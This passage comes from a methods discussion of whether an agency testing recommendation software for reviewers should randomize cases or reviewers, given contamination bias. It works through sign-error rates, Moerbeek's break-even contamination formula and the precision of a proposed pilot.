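The direction of the bias also matters. Suppose recommendations reduce errors by 2 points, but contamination makes the reduction look 1 point smaller. A case-randomized trial would then get the sign of the effect wrong about 1% of the time, and a reviewer-randomized trial 13% of the time. If recommendations instead increase errors by half a point, and contamination biases the estimate by 1 point in their favor, the case-randomized trial would get the sign wrong 88% of the time and the reviewer-randomized trial 39% of the time.

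Trialists often ask a narrower question, which is when contamination makes cluster randomization the cheaper way to detect an effect. Moerbeek, in *Randomization of Clusters Versus Randomization of Persons Within Clusters*, calculates that point. In the simplest version, contamination removes a share c of the effect, so a case-randomized trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many cases. Setting this equal to the design effect gives

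$$c = 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{design effect}}}$$

With the agency's design effect of 17, c is 0.76, so contamination would have to reduce the measured effect by about three quarters before randomizing reviewers became the better way to detect it. The rule suits an agency that only wants to know whether recommendations have any effect. It tolerates too much contamination for an agency that must weigh the size of the benefit against the cost of the software, and it doesn't apply when contamination exaggerates the effect.

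The agency's own two-level pilot would estimate the bias caused by randomizing cases, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, or 1.3 with past audits. The smaller standard error is enough to distinguish a 4-point bias from none, but not to determine whether a smaller bias is above or below the break-even point.
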